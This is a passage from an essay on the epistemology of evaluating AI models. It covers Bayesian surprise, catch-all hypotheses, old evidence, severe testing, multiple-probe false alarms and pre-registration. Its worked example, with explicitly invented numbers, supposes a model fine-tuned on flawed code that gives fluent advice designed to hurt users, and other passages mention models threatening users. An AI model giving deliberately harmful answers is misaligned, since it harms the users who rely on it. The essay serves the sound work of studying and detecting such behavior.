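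In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich notes that an event can surprise us without contradicting anything we were actively expecting. The explosion of the moon, for example, would surprise people who had never thought about it. On his general account of such cases, as Baras reports it, an improbable event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the assumptions that made it seem improbable. Rolling ten fives makes it much less probable that the die is fair. Psychologists Maguire, Moser and colleagues similarly argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that surprising observations undermine a person's existing model of the situation.

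Horwich also describes a surprising event as one that would be highly probable under some initially implausible alternative. Baras points out that this is a separate condition, because an event can lower the probability of an assumption without being highly probable under such an alternative. For example, suppose an assumption has a prior of 0.9, and an event with an overall probability of 0.001 lowers it to 0.5. The event's probability if the assumption is false is then 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.005, which is five times its overall probability but still very low. An evaluator can therefore have good reason to doubt an assumption about a model before anyone has a hypothesis that explains the behavior well.

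Some philosophers, including Harker in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), object that we can be surprised even when no assumption is in doubt. If we had conclusive evidence that a die was fair and then rolled ten fives, we would probably be even more surprised. Baras replies that this is true of the feeling of surprise, but the feeling is not always a reason to look for an explanation. A lottery winner is astonished but has no reason to suspect the draw. Conversely, nobody is surprised when a coin that has landed heads a thousand times does so again, but the run still needs explaining.

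### A model trained on bad code

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Developers fine-tune a model on computer code that contains security flaws. An evaluator considers three hypotheses about the result:

- The model learned a narrow habit: it copies the kinds of answers in its training data and otherwise behaves as before.
- Its character changed broadly, so that it tries to harm users whatever the subject.
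- The training damaged it, so that it often answers incoherently.

The evaluator then asks a question unrelated to code, such as what to cook for dinner, and the model gives a fluent answer designed to hurt the user.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.00085 | 0.03 |
| Broad change | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.93 |
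| Incoherence | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.02685, the overall probability of the answer. Dividing each product by this sum gives the posteriors. The broad change was initially 17 times less probable than the narrow habit, but the answer is 500 times as probable under the broad change, so the broad change is now about 29 times more probable. The answer is also surprising in Horwich's sense, because it lowers the probability of the narrow habit, the assumption that made it improbable, from 0.85 to 0.03.

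Another answer could be about as improbable but support a different hypothesis. Suppose the model had responded with random characters, and the likelihoods of this under the three hypotheses were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2. The overall probability of that response would be about 2%, close to that of the malicious answer, but the probability of incoherence would rise to 0.96. An answer with a likelihood of 0.027 under all three hypotheses would leave their probabilities unchanged.

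Wesley Salmon showed in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990) that evidence should reverse a preference between two theories if the likelihood ratio in favor of the less probable theory is greater than the prior odds against it. Here those odds are 17 to 1. If the malicious answer has a probability of 0.5 under the broad change, the evaluator should prefer the broad-change hypothesis as long as the answer's probability under the narrow habit is below 0.5/17, or about 0.03. The evaluator does not need to know that this second probability is exactly 0.001, but does need to be confident that it is well below 3%. That confidence may be misplaced if this answer was the one odd result among thousands of tests, since that many tests make a false alarm more likely.

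### When the evaluators did not know the data

Now suppose the evaluators search the training data and find ordinary conversations among the code, with malicious answers of the same kind. A model that only copies its training data would often give such answers. The likelihood under the narrow habit was really 0.5, and the results change completely:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Corrected likelihood | Posterior |
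|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Broad change | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Incoherence | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The likelihood ratio between the narrow habit and the broad change is now 1, so the odds between them stay at 17 to 1. Both become slightly more probable, and incoherence becomes less probable. Someone who had read the data would have given the malicious answer an overall probability of 0.45 and would hardly have been surprised. The evaluators were surprised because they didn't know the data well enough, and their surprise was not evidence of a broad change in the model.

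This calculation keeps the original priors. Malicious conversations might well be more likely than bad code to change a model's character, and if so, the evaluators should start with a higher probability for the broad change. They would do so because of the contents of the data, and the model's answer would still not favor either hypothesis.

The original likelihood of 0.001 assumed that the training data almost certainly contained no malicious conversations. If such conversations would make the answer 50% probable under the narrow habit, the chance that the data contained them could be at most 0.002, because 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. Few people should be that sure about a dataset they haven't read. With a 5% chance of malicious conversations, the likelihood would have been about 0.025. The same answer would then have left the narrow habit with a probability of 0.45 and the broad change with 0.53,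 and the evaluators would have been undecided before anyone searched the data.

Asking more questions would not have helped much, because malicious conversations in the training data would explain all of the malicious answers at once. The answers are not independent evidence, so two of them don't give a likelihood ratio of 500 × 500. If such conversations are the only way that a narrow habit could produce malice, and there is a 5% chance that the data contains them, the likelihood ratio is 20 after the first answer and still 20 after the hundredth. Reading the training data would be more informative than asking another hundred such questions.

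Defenders of the narrow habit can't get the same benefit by assuming that the data contain malicious conversations. Salmon discusses a famous example from astronomy. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus held, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody in Galileo's time could see this. Copernicans could explain the missing shift by adding that the stars are enormously far away. The combined theory made the missing shift certain, but its prior also had to cover the added claim, which few people at the time found plausible. Astronomers later measured the shift and confirmed the distances. Similarly, "the model learned a narrow habit and its data contain malicious conversations" has a low prior until someone finds the conversations.

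### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

The posteriors in these tables add up to 1 only because the evaluator assumed that one of the three hypotheses was true. The networks that judged brackets by the first symbol show how this assumption can fail. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the stated hypotheses is true, makes the list complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which the catch-all is that the symptoms come from a disease the doctors have not named.

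To use the catch-all in Bayes' theorem, the evaluator needs its likelihood. This is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses:

P(E | catch-all) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁ | catch-all) + P(E | A₂) × P(A₂ | catch-all) + …

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the hypotheses that nobody has thought of. The evaluator can't calculate how probable a malicious answer is under A₁, or weight A₁ against the other hypotheses, without knowing what A₁ is. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the problem "utterly intractable", since solving it would require predicting the future history of science. *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* makes the related point that comparing a hypothesis only with its negation looks simple, even though the negation may cover many different hypotheses.

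The missing number can matter a great deal. Give the catch-all a prior of 0.05 in the bad-code example, before anyone finds the malicious conversations, and reduce the other priors in proportion:

| Likelihood under the catch-all | Posterior of broad change | Posterior of catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Statisticians have argued about how serious this is. In a discussion reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2017), Dennis Lindley was willing to set aside a small probability for other hypotheses and calculate as usual with the rest. George Barnard objected that the final probabilities would then depend on how much was set aside, and that probabilities from experiments with different unspecified alternatives would not be comparable. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) includes one reply, that a "something else"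 hypothesis is workable as long as one honestly thinks it rather improbable.

The table shows that this isn't always enough. The catch-all can rise from a prior of 5% to 66%, because the listed hypotheses together made the answer so improbable. A low overall probability for the result doesn't support any listed hypothesis, but it can be a sign that the list is incomplete if there is reason to think that some unlisted hypothesis would make the result much more probable. The exact wording of an answer rarely gives such a reason, but a coherent pattern of malice may.

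Nineteenth-century optics had a problem of this kind. Physicists debated whether light consisted of particles or waves. David Brewster discovered that some gases absorb light of one precise color but let through nearly identical colors. He preferred the particle theory and counted this against the wave theory, though neither could explain it. Salmon observes that, in hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis that some other theory was correct was looking very strong. This absorption turned out to involve the structure of atoms, which physicists did not understand until they had replaced classical physics.

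Salmon's own solution is to compare only the theories that people have actually proposed, which removes both the catch-all and P(E) from the calculation. In every row of the table above, the broad change is still 29 times as probable as the narrow habit. But such a comparison can decisively favor one theory over another even if neither is true. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which was certain under Copernicus's theory and impossible under Ptolemy's. It was also certain under Tycho Brahe's theory, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

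#### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists are often in this position without knowing it. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009), he calls our inability to consider all the serious alternatives the most significant challenge to the view that our best theories are true.

Stanford examined 19th-century theories of heredity for historical evidence, as Ruhmkorff's *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* recounts. Darwin supposed that parents' features directly cause those of their offspring. He did not consider that both might have a common cause, which we now know to be genetic material.

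The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this worry before Stanford did. He asked whether light had to be a wave if it was not a stream of projectiles: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Stanford adds a claim about how plausible the missing alternatives are. Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* summarizes his argument as saying that in fundamental areas of science, there are very likely unconceived theories at least as plausible as the best current ones. If that is right, the best current theory cannot be more than 50% probable, because the unconceived theories are together at least as probable.

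Many philosophers think this is too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Philip Kitcher's reply to worries about possible rival theories: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". On this view, the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to stop believing a well-supported theory.

For claims about models, the answer probably depends on the model. Researchers could count how many of the bracket networks followed a rule that was not on their list, and only a small group did, so the 50% limit would have been too strict there. Nobody can make such a count for a single large model, and the possible rules are far more varied. An evaluator of such a model has good reason to report that the behavior is 500 times as likely under a broad change as under a narrow habit, but much less reason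 to report that a broad change is 93% probable.

When someone does think of a new hypothesis, the evaluator needs a way to add it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes one proposal, which is to give the new hypothesis some of the probability while keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. In the bad-code example, the odds between the broad change and the narrow habit stay at 29 to 1. If the new hypothesis is about as probable as the broad change, the probability of the broad change falls from 0.93 to a little under one half, even though the model has done nothing new.

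John Earman objected that a person who has to act needs to know how probable a hypothesis is, not only how it compares with the others under consideration. Some decision theorists reply that people often decide using simplifying assumptions. That may be unavoidable, but assuming that the list of hypotheses is complete is risky when a behavior has just surprised everyone who wrote the list.

### Results that were already known

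Evaluators often learn of a behavior before they work out its implications. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that Bayes' theorem seems to give the wrong answer in such cases, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once a person is certain of a result E, P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | H) for any hypothesis H. The theorem then reduces to P(H | E) = P(H), so the result doesn't support any hypothesis. Yet Copernicus supported his theory with observations made over thousands of years, and in 1915 Einstein supported his with the already known motion of Mercury.

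An obvious reply is to use the probability that the person would have given the result before learning of it. Glymour agrees that this works for coin tosses, where there is a clear moment before the toss, but doubts that it works for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Belief in the anomaly grew gradually, so no single earlier probability is the right one to use. Leverrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the 19th century, and Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890. Both used an approximation that might have produced the whole effect, and this doubt remained until Doolittle confirmed the result by a different method in 1912.

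Howson nevertheless defended a solution of this type, calculating support with probabilities chosen as if the result were not yet known, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A model test is usually more like a coin toss than like Mercury's orbit, because the evaluators know when they ran it and can ask what each hypothesis implied beforehand. The approach is harder to apply to a behavior that users have been reporting in various forms for months.

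#### Learning what a hypothesis implies

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber considers why Einstein's confidence in his theory rose in 1915, although he already knew about Mercury's motion. Garber thinks it rose because Einstein discovered that the theory implied that motion. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent such a discovery, because it assumes that an ideal reasoner knows every logical truth from the start. Garber shows how to relax this assumption, so that a person can be uncertain whether a hypothesis implies a result.

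His numbers fit a bracket example. A network answers yes to a string of sixty brackets that begins with a closing one. An evaluator knows this but has not counted the brackets, so it is unclear whether the equal-count rule implies a yes. The evaluator's probabilities are:

| | Rule implies yes | Rule does not imply yes |
|---|---|---|
| Network learned equal counting | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network learned something else | 0.1 | 0.5 |

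Before counting the brackets, the evaluator gives equal counting a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The evaluator then finds thirty brackets of each kind, so only the first column remains possible and the probability rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the numbers had been unequal, it would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The evaluator has learned what the hypothesis implied about the network's behavior, but nothing more about the behavior itself.

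People who study language models can overlook what their own views imply. Suppose some evaluators believe that fine-tuning makes a model more like the sort of person who would write the training text. They expect a model trained on flawed code to write flawed code, but never ask what else a person who deliberately plants security flaws might say. They are then surprised when the model gives malicious advice about dinner. They shouldn't count this surprise against their view, because the view made such advice fairly probable. Once they see this, they should become more confident in it.

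The evaluators would also have been wrong to use a likelihood of 0.001 for the malicious answer under this view. A likelihood depends on what a hypothesis implies, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Here they already had everything they needed to work it out, whereas in their mistake about the training data they lacked a fact that they could find only by looking. Baras and Na'aman describe a similar failure in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, in which a man sees his friends' bicycles outside his home on his birthday and is still astonished by the party inside. They argue that his surprise is unfitting because he should have expected the party.

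Garber adds, however, that if a person built a hypothesis to account for a result, and knew from the start that it did, then noticing that it implies the result adds no support, because the hypothesis's initial probability already reflects this.

Philosophers still dispute whether Garber solved the problem. His theorem shows that learning of an implication can raise a hypothesis's probability, but not that it must. Glymour replied that the interesting question is what kind of connection makes evidence relevant to a theory, and that degrees of belief are a side effect. Howson later argued that approaches like Garber's can't work and that ordinary Bayesian methods are enough. More recent versions also cover hypotheses that only make a result probable, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticizes them as unsound or poorly motivated. This criticism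 matters for the evaluators in the example, because their view made the malicious advice probable without implying it.

The two approaches seem to serve different purposes. Howson's measures how strongly a behavior supports a hypothesis, while Garber's describes how a person's confidence may change when they notice a connection they had missed. To measure support, evaluators can work out how probable each hypothesis made the behavior, given what they knew before the test, and compare those likelihoods. If their own hypothesis made the behavior probable, they were surprised because of an error in their reasoning, and the surprise gives them no reason to abandon the hypothesis.

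## When is a surprise a product of the search for surprises?

In the bad-code example, the evaluator asked one question and got a malicious answer. If the evaluator had instead asked thousands of questions and reported only the strangest answer, a reader might see the same transcript. But thousands of questions are much more likely than one to turn up an answer that looks malicious, even if the model's character has not changed.

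### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's theory of evidence takes account of how people arrived at a result. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) sets two conditions for good evidence. The data must fit the hypothesis, and a fit that good must be very improbable if the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. Mayo thinks people value novel predictions because such predictions often test a hypothesis severely, but that a test can be severe without novelty.

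The simplest example in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996) is of a teacher who averages the SAT scores of everyone in her logic class and gets 1121. She then uses the scores to build the hypothesis "the class average is 1121". Giere would conclude that the scores can't support this hypothesis, because a hypothesis built this way would fit the scores whatever they were.

Mayo replies that "no matter what" has two meanings. The teacher will find an average that fits no matter what the scores are. But it is not true that she would arrive at 1121 no matter what the true average was. If it had been 1090, she would have arrived at 1090. As long as she adds correctly, her method always produces a true hypothesis, so the test could hardly be more severe.

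### Hunting for correlations

Other ways of building a hypothesis from data often produce false ones. *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo, 1996) takes an example from the social scientist Leslie Kish. In the late 1940s, researchers looked for links between how parents had nursed, weaned and toilet-trained their children and what the children were like later. They found, for instance, that late bladder training was associated with little nail biting.

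The researchers had run 460 tests, of which 18 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If there were no real link, a difference large enough to reach that level would appear by chance no more than 5% of the time. Kish pointed out that chance alone would produce about 23 such results in 460 tests, slightly more than the study had found. Only 11 of the 18 went in the direction that psychoanalytic writings had led people to expect.

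The social scientist Hanan Selvin calculated that if someone runs 20 independent tests for links that don't exist, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who reports that result as significant at the 5% level is giving the error rate of a single planned test, not of the search. Selvin added that tests on the same group of people are not really independent, which makes the true error rate very hard to calculate.

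Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo needs one definition of severity to approve of measurements and another to reject hunting. Their example of a measurement is a desk found to be about 150 centimeters wide. If "so good a fit" means a fit with the particular hypothesis proposed, the measurement passes, because the tape would probably not have read 150 if the desk were some other width. But the nail-biting result also passes, because that particular link had only a 5% chance of appearing if it wasn't real.

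Alternatively, "so good a fit" could mean a fit with whatever hypothesis the person would have proposed. The nail-biting result then fails, as it should, because a search through hundreds of links was almost sure to find one that fitted. Unfortunately, the desk measurement fails too, because the person would have proposed whatever width the tape showed.

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, rejects both readings. She asks how often the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing a hypothesis, would lead to a false conclusion. Measuring a desk rarely leads to a false conclusion about its size, but searching through 20 nonexistent links and reporting the most striking one does so 64% of the time. She therefore puts the severity of that test at only about 0.36.

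This reply handles both cases with one definition, but the 64% figure holds only if none of the links is real. In 1987 Clark Glymour and three colleagues objected to judging a search by this worst case, because people who look for causes usually have good reason to think there are some. Mayo answers that a significance test is meant to rule out chance, and that a search that often mistakes chance for a real effect can't do this. In *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, Iseda (1999) accepts that data used to build a hypothesis can test it severely, but doubts that severity matches our intuitions about good tests any better than use-novelty does.

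### A thousand probes

Evaluators of language models can search much faster than the researchers in Kish's example. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 automated probes on a model, each testing for a different unexpected behavior. Each probe has a 0.5% chance of reporting a behavior when the model doesn't have it.

If the model has none of the behaviors, the evaluator should expect 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 false alarms. If the probes also err independently, the probability of at least one is

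1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The evaluator is therefore 99.3% likely to find something, and whatever turns up may well be a behavior that nobody expected.

Now suppose the model really has two of the 1,000 behaviors, and that a probe detects a real behavior 80% of the time. The evaluator then expects 1.6 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, so only 24% of the alarms are correct. Repeating the probes that raised an alarm, with fresh prompts, removes nearly all of the false ones:

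| | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1.6 | 5.0 | 24% |
| After the repeat | 1.28 | 0.02 | 98% |
| After the repeat, if one false alarm has a lasting cause | 1.28 | 1.02 | 56% |

A repeat test needs new prompts because the old ones may have caused the error. If the model and the grader are not random, running the same prompt again will produce the same mistake. The repeat also gives a fairer estimate of how common a behavior is, since the first run flagged some probes partly because they happened to score unusually high.

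The last row of the table shows the limits of this method. Suppose the grading program counts any quotation of a threat as a threat by the model. It will make the same mistake on new prompts about the same subject, so those prompts won't expose the false alarm. The evaluator can catch it only with a check that doesn't share the fault, such as having a person read the answers.

Instead of repeating probes, the evaluator could make every probe stricter. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the first run below 5% would require cutting each probe's false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.005%, and the probes would then miss more real behaviors. Repeating only the handful of probes that raised alarms leaves about a 2.5% chance that any false alarm survives, provided that the errors are independent.

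Bayes' theorem gives the same 24% after the first run. If two of 1,000 behaviors are real, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 499. An alarm is 0.8/0.005 = 160 times as probable if the behavior is real as if it isn't, so the odds become 160 to 499. On this calculation, the evaluator should doubt the alarm because the behavior was so improbable to begin with. The other 999 probes don't weaken the evidence. If independent reasons had justified a prior of 50%, the same alarm would have raised the probability to over 99%. This supports part of Glymour's objection, since a search through plausible candidates deserves more trust than one through arbitrary ones.

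The reader of a report can make this calculation only if the evaluator says how many probes they ran. A reader who sees a single alarm will assume that the evaluator had a reason to look for that behavior, and may give it far too high a prior.

### Choices that create an apparent behavior

Evaluators also search for surprises when they adjust a test after seeing its results, and these adjustments are harder to count than probes. The prompt's wording is the most obvious thing to adjust. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, compared 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate toward it. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the opposite effect. A researcher could have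 reported any of these results by choosing a version that produced it.

An evaluator can also search for surprises by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. A higher temperature makes improbable words more common. Even at a fixed temperature, an evaluator can draw many answers and show only the strangest. If one answer in 200 is strange, 460 draws give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

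Another language model often grades the answers, and its settings also matter. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models to classify 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers assumed that people wrote all of them, because public language models were not yet widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but up to 13% when it read them in batches of ten. Someone who tried only the batches could have reported that AI wrote up to 13% of the reviews.

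The threshold for reporting a behavior can have a similar effect. In a second task, models read pairs of food diaries and said which of two days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs, and Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. The threshold would have to be 59% to keep that chance below 5%.

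Developers can also search over training runs. The bracket networks and the models that D'Amour and colleagues studied behaved differently when only the random seed changed. Suppose a team fine-tunes ten models on the same data, and one of them starts to threaten users. The behavior is real, but readers of a paper that describes only this model will think the data usually has this effect, so the team should report the results for all ten.

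A false result can become well known even if no single team searches for surprises. Suppose 20 teams each run one careful test, at the 5% level, for a behavior that a model doesn't have. By Selvin's calculation, there is a 64% chance that at least one team finds it. If the other teams find their results too dull to publish, readers will see one striking paper and no failures. The paper can correctly report a 5% error rate for its own test while readers remain unaware of the 64% rate for all 20 together.

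### Rare outputs that are real

A heavy search can find harmless answers that the grader misread, but it can also find bad outputs that the model does produce, though rarely. If a model writes a threat once in a million conversations and has 50 million conversations a day, users would receive about 50 threats a day. Rare outputs matter even more when a model can take actions that nobody can reverse.

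Mayo's example of a dented car shows why searching does not discredit a find of this kind. After someone hit her 1976 Camaro, she searched for a car with a tail fin that matched the dent. Police then had the driver of one such car back up to hers. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had picked the suspect because his car fitted the dent, but the match and the paint would have been very improbable if another car had been responsible.

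Reading the full record of a conversation can serve the same purpose in model evaluation. If the record contains the threat, and no software error put it there, the model can produce threats under those conditions, however many conversations the evaluator searched. It is a much stronger claim that the model tends to threaten people, or that training has changed its character, and to support either one the evaluator has to know how many conversations there were and how often threats appeared in them.

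It also helps to run the same prompt many times. An output that appears about once in 10,000 runs, whatever the prompt, may be a product of random sampling. If it appears in most runs of one unusual prompt, something in that prompt is causing it. Whoever wrote the prompt may have asked for that output, or it may come from a rule that ordinary inputs don't reveal. For example, strings like `())(` revealed the networks whose answers depended only on the first symbol.

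### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, measurements and analysis before seeing the results. Psychologists adopted it after learning how often their findings failed to hold up. In a large project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration limits selective reporting, though researchers may also choose to register different kinds of studies.

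Some machine-learning researchers now do the same. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive pre-training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had also named seven results that would count decisively against their predictions, and two of these occurred. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses separate labels for predictions fixed before scoring, exploratory analyses, and claims that the researchers formulated after seeing the result, so readers can see which results involved a search.

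Registration is harder to enforce for language models than for human subjects, because a researcher can try the whole experiment before registering it. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the prompts, settings and analysis, then using the first suitable model released afterwards, since researchers can't tune a test to a model that doesn't exist yet. In their data, 17 of 23 false effects in the peer-review task vanished on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the calorie task. They then registered their own experiment, and six of seven false effects did not carry over. In simulations with real effects added to the calorie data, testing the next model detected them about as often as testing the same model again.

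These figures are weaker evidence of differences between models than they seem. Only 24% of all usable results in the calorie task reached the 53% threshold, so if results on successive models were unrelated, about 76% of the false effects would have vanished, close to the 73% that did. Most of them were probably noise that would have vanished in any new test.

In the peer-review task, 12% of results reached the threshold, so about 88% of the false effects should have vanished by chance. Only 74% did, which suggests that some errors are common to several models. Four models from Anthropic and Google labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written when they read them in batches, so replacing one grader with another will not always expose a mistake. The proposal works better for graders than for the model under evaluation, because a threat that disappears in the next model may reflect a real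 difference between the models.

John Horton and colleagues doubted that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replied that low costs make it easier to search until something works. Both have a point. If a model is public, skeptics can test a surprising claim with their own prompts in an afternoon, which is better evidence than a registration form. A record of what the researchers planned is much more valuable when skeptics can't do this because the model is unreleased or the result depends on an expensive training run.

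Publishing the code solves only part of the problem, because others can repeat the reported test but can't see which tests the researchers abandoned. Dishonest researchers can also explore freely and register only what worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers can lie in their answers, but honest answers still help readers judge the work.

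Strict rules also have drawbacks. Under the plan for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only", and a single deviation did so. Even a study that follows its plan perfectly can test nothing if the software fails. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a registered study of a transcription tool, therefore added a check after the experiment that the intended change had taken place.

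The most serious objection is that exploration finds things no one would have thought to register. Evans's team discovered by accident that old bird names could make a model act as if it lived in the 19th century, and it is hard to imagine anyone planning to test for that. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a registered follow-up. This is a good answer for a single finding, but an evaluation made up only of registered tests would still miss every behavior nobody had imagined, so evaluators need to search widely before they decide what to register. The insecure-code study that reported emergent misalignment used both selected and pre-registered questions.

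## Does behavior on unseen inputs show what a model has learned?

A wide search for unexpected behavior mostly uses inputs that the model was not trained on. The model's behavior on these inputs does not necessarily reveal the rule it learned. "New" can mean that the input is new to the model or that the behavior is new to the evaluators, and either can happen without the other.

| | Evaluators expected the behavior | Evaluators did not expect it |
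|---|---|---|
| Input was in the training data | A bracket network accepts `(())`, one of its training strings. This supports every rule that fits the training data, so it favors none of them. | A model fine-tuned on bad code repeats a malicious answer from a conversation in its data that nobody had read. This is evidence about what the data contain. |
| Input was not in the training data | A network trained on one hospital's tissue samples finds cancer in another hospital's samples. This counts against rules that work only for the first hospital. | Tülu 3 denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod. This favors "deny any premise in this form" over "deny false premises". |

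The row a behavior falls in can affect what it is evidence for, but the column by itself does not.

It isn't always obvious which row an input belongs in. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph of a panda whose pixels researchers had altered too slightly for a person to notice. An image network labeled the altered version a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. A person would say the network had been given the same picture twice. Conversely, a new photograph may not differ from the training photographs in any way that affects the network.

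### When an output counts as a prediction

Machine learning researchers call every output of a model a prediction, even when the input comes from the training set. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask how many of these outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. They start from Roger White's definitions, which draw the usual distinction between accommodation and prediction but require in both cases that the theory entails the result and that the result is true.

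White describes theorizing as selecting a theory "off the platonic library shelf". A trained model is not obviously a theory, but training similarly selects one set of weights from all those the network's design allows. Pizzochero and Ratti replace truth with correctness, judged by a standard independent of the model, such as a pathologist's diagnosis. They replace entailment with the fact that, once training has fixed the weights, the input determines the output (or only the probabilities of the words, if a language model picks them partly at random). A correct output is then an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

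Read literally, this makes every correct answer to an unseen input a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti reject that reading using Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Dennett imagined different pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots, that all show five evenly spaced black bars. Anyone can transmit such a picture by listing all 900 dots, but describing the bars takes less information. In Dennett's sense, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list.

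Training also compresses data, so a network that has learned to recognize cancer has a rule much shorter than a list of its training images and labels. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore claim that training selects a model for how it handles patterns, rather than individual inputs. An output is an accommodation to the extent that its input contains patterns on which training selected the model.

They illustrate this with an image network trained to detect breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue. The training patches came from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center, and they repeated the training five times with different random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

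The average AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital. It was 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from a second hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

On their account, some patterns in a patch come from the hospital's methods and others from the cancer. An unseen patch from the first hospital shares both kinds of pattern with the training patches, so a correct answer is a pure accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares only the cancer patterns, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shared no patterns with the training data, which the model could classify correctly only by luck.

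With this last step, the definitions alone rule out pure predictions, so no experiment could find one. The same would be true for a human pathologist who learned from examples. The experiment can at most show how close a network's correct answers are to either end of the scale.

### The prediction score

To place an output on the scale, Pizzochero and Ratti measure how far its input lies from the training inputs, using the network's own representation of each image. This is a list of 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Write z(x) for the list belonging to input x, rescaled so that, as a vector, it has length 1. The prediction score is

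S(x) = Dₖ(x) / √2, where Dₖ(x) = (1/k) × [‖z(x) − z(x₁)‖ + … + ‖z(x) − z(xₖ)‖].

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k training inputs whose representations are nearest to that of x, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. None of the 512 numbers in a representation is negative, so two representations can be at most 90 degrees apart, a distance of √2. Dividing by √2 makes S range from 0, for an input whose representation matches those of its training neighbors, to 1, for an input whose representation is as far from theirs as possible.

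For example, if k = 2 and the two nearest training inputs lie 10 and 20 degrees from x, their distances are 0.17 and 0.35, the average is 0.26, and S is 0.18.

For one of the five trained networks, correct answers on the second hospital's patches had a median score of 0.11 at k = 10. An input would get that score if its ten nearest neighbors were all about 9 degrees away. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Incorrect answers had a median score of 0.19, or about 15 degrees. The network was less confident in correct answers with higher scores (rank correlation −0.85 at k = 100).

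Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are closer to accommodation, and that the outputs closest to prediction are most likely to be wrong.

They also tested this on a larger model, ESM-2, Meta's 650-million-parameter protein sequence model, whose training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill the gaps. The 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 at k = 10. The full training set was too large to use, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 sequences. Using the full set could have lowered the scores but not raised them, because it might contain nearer neighbors.

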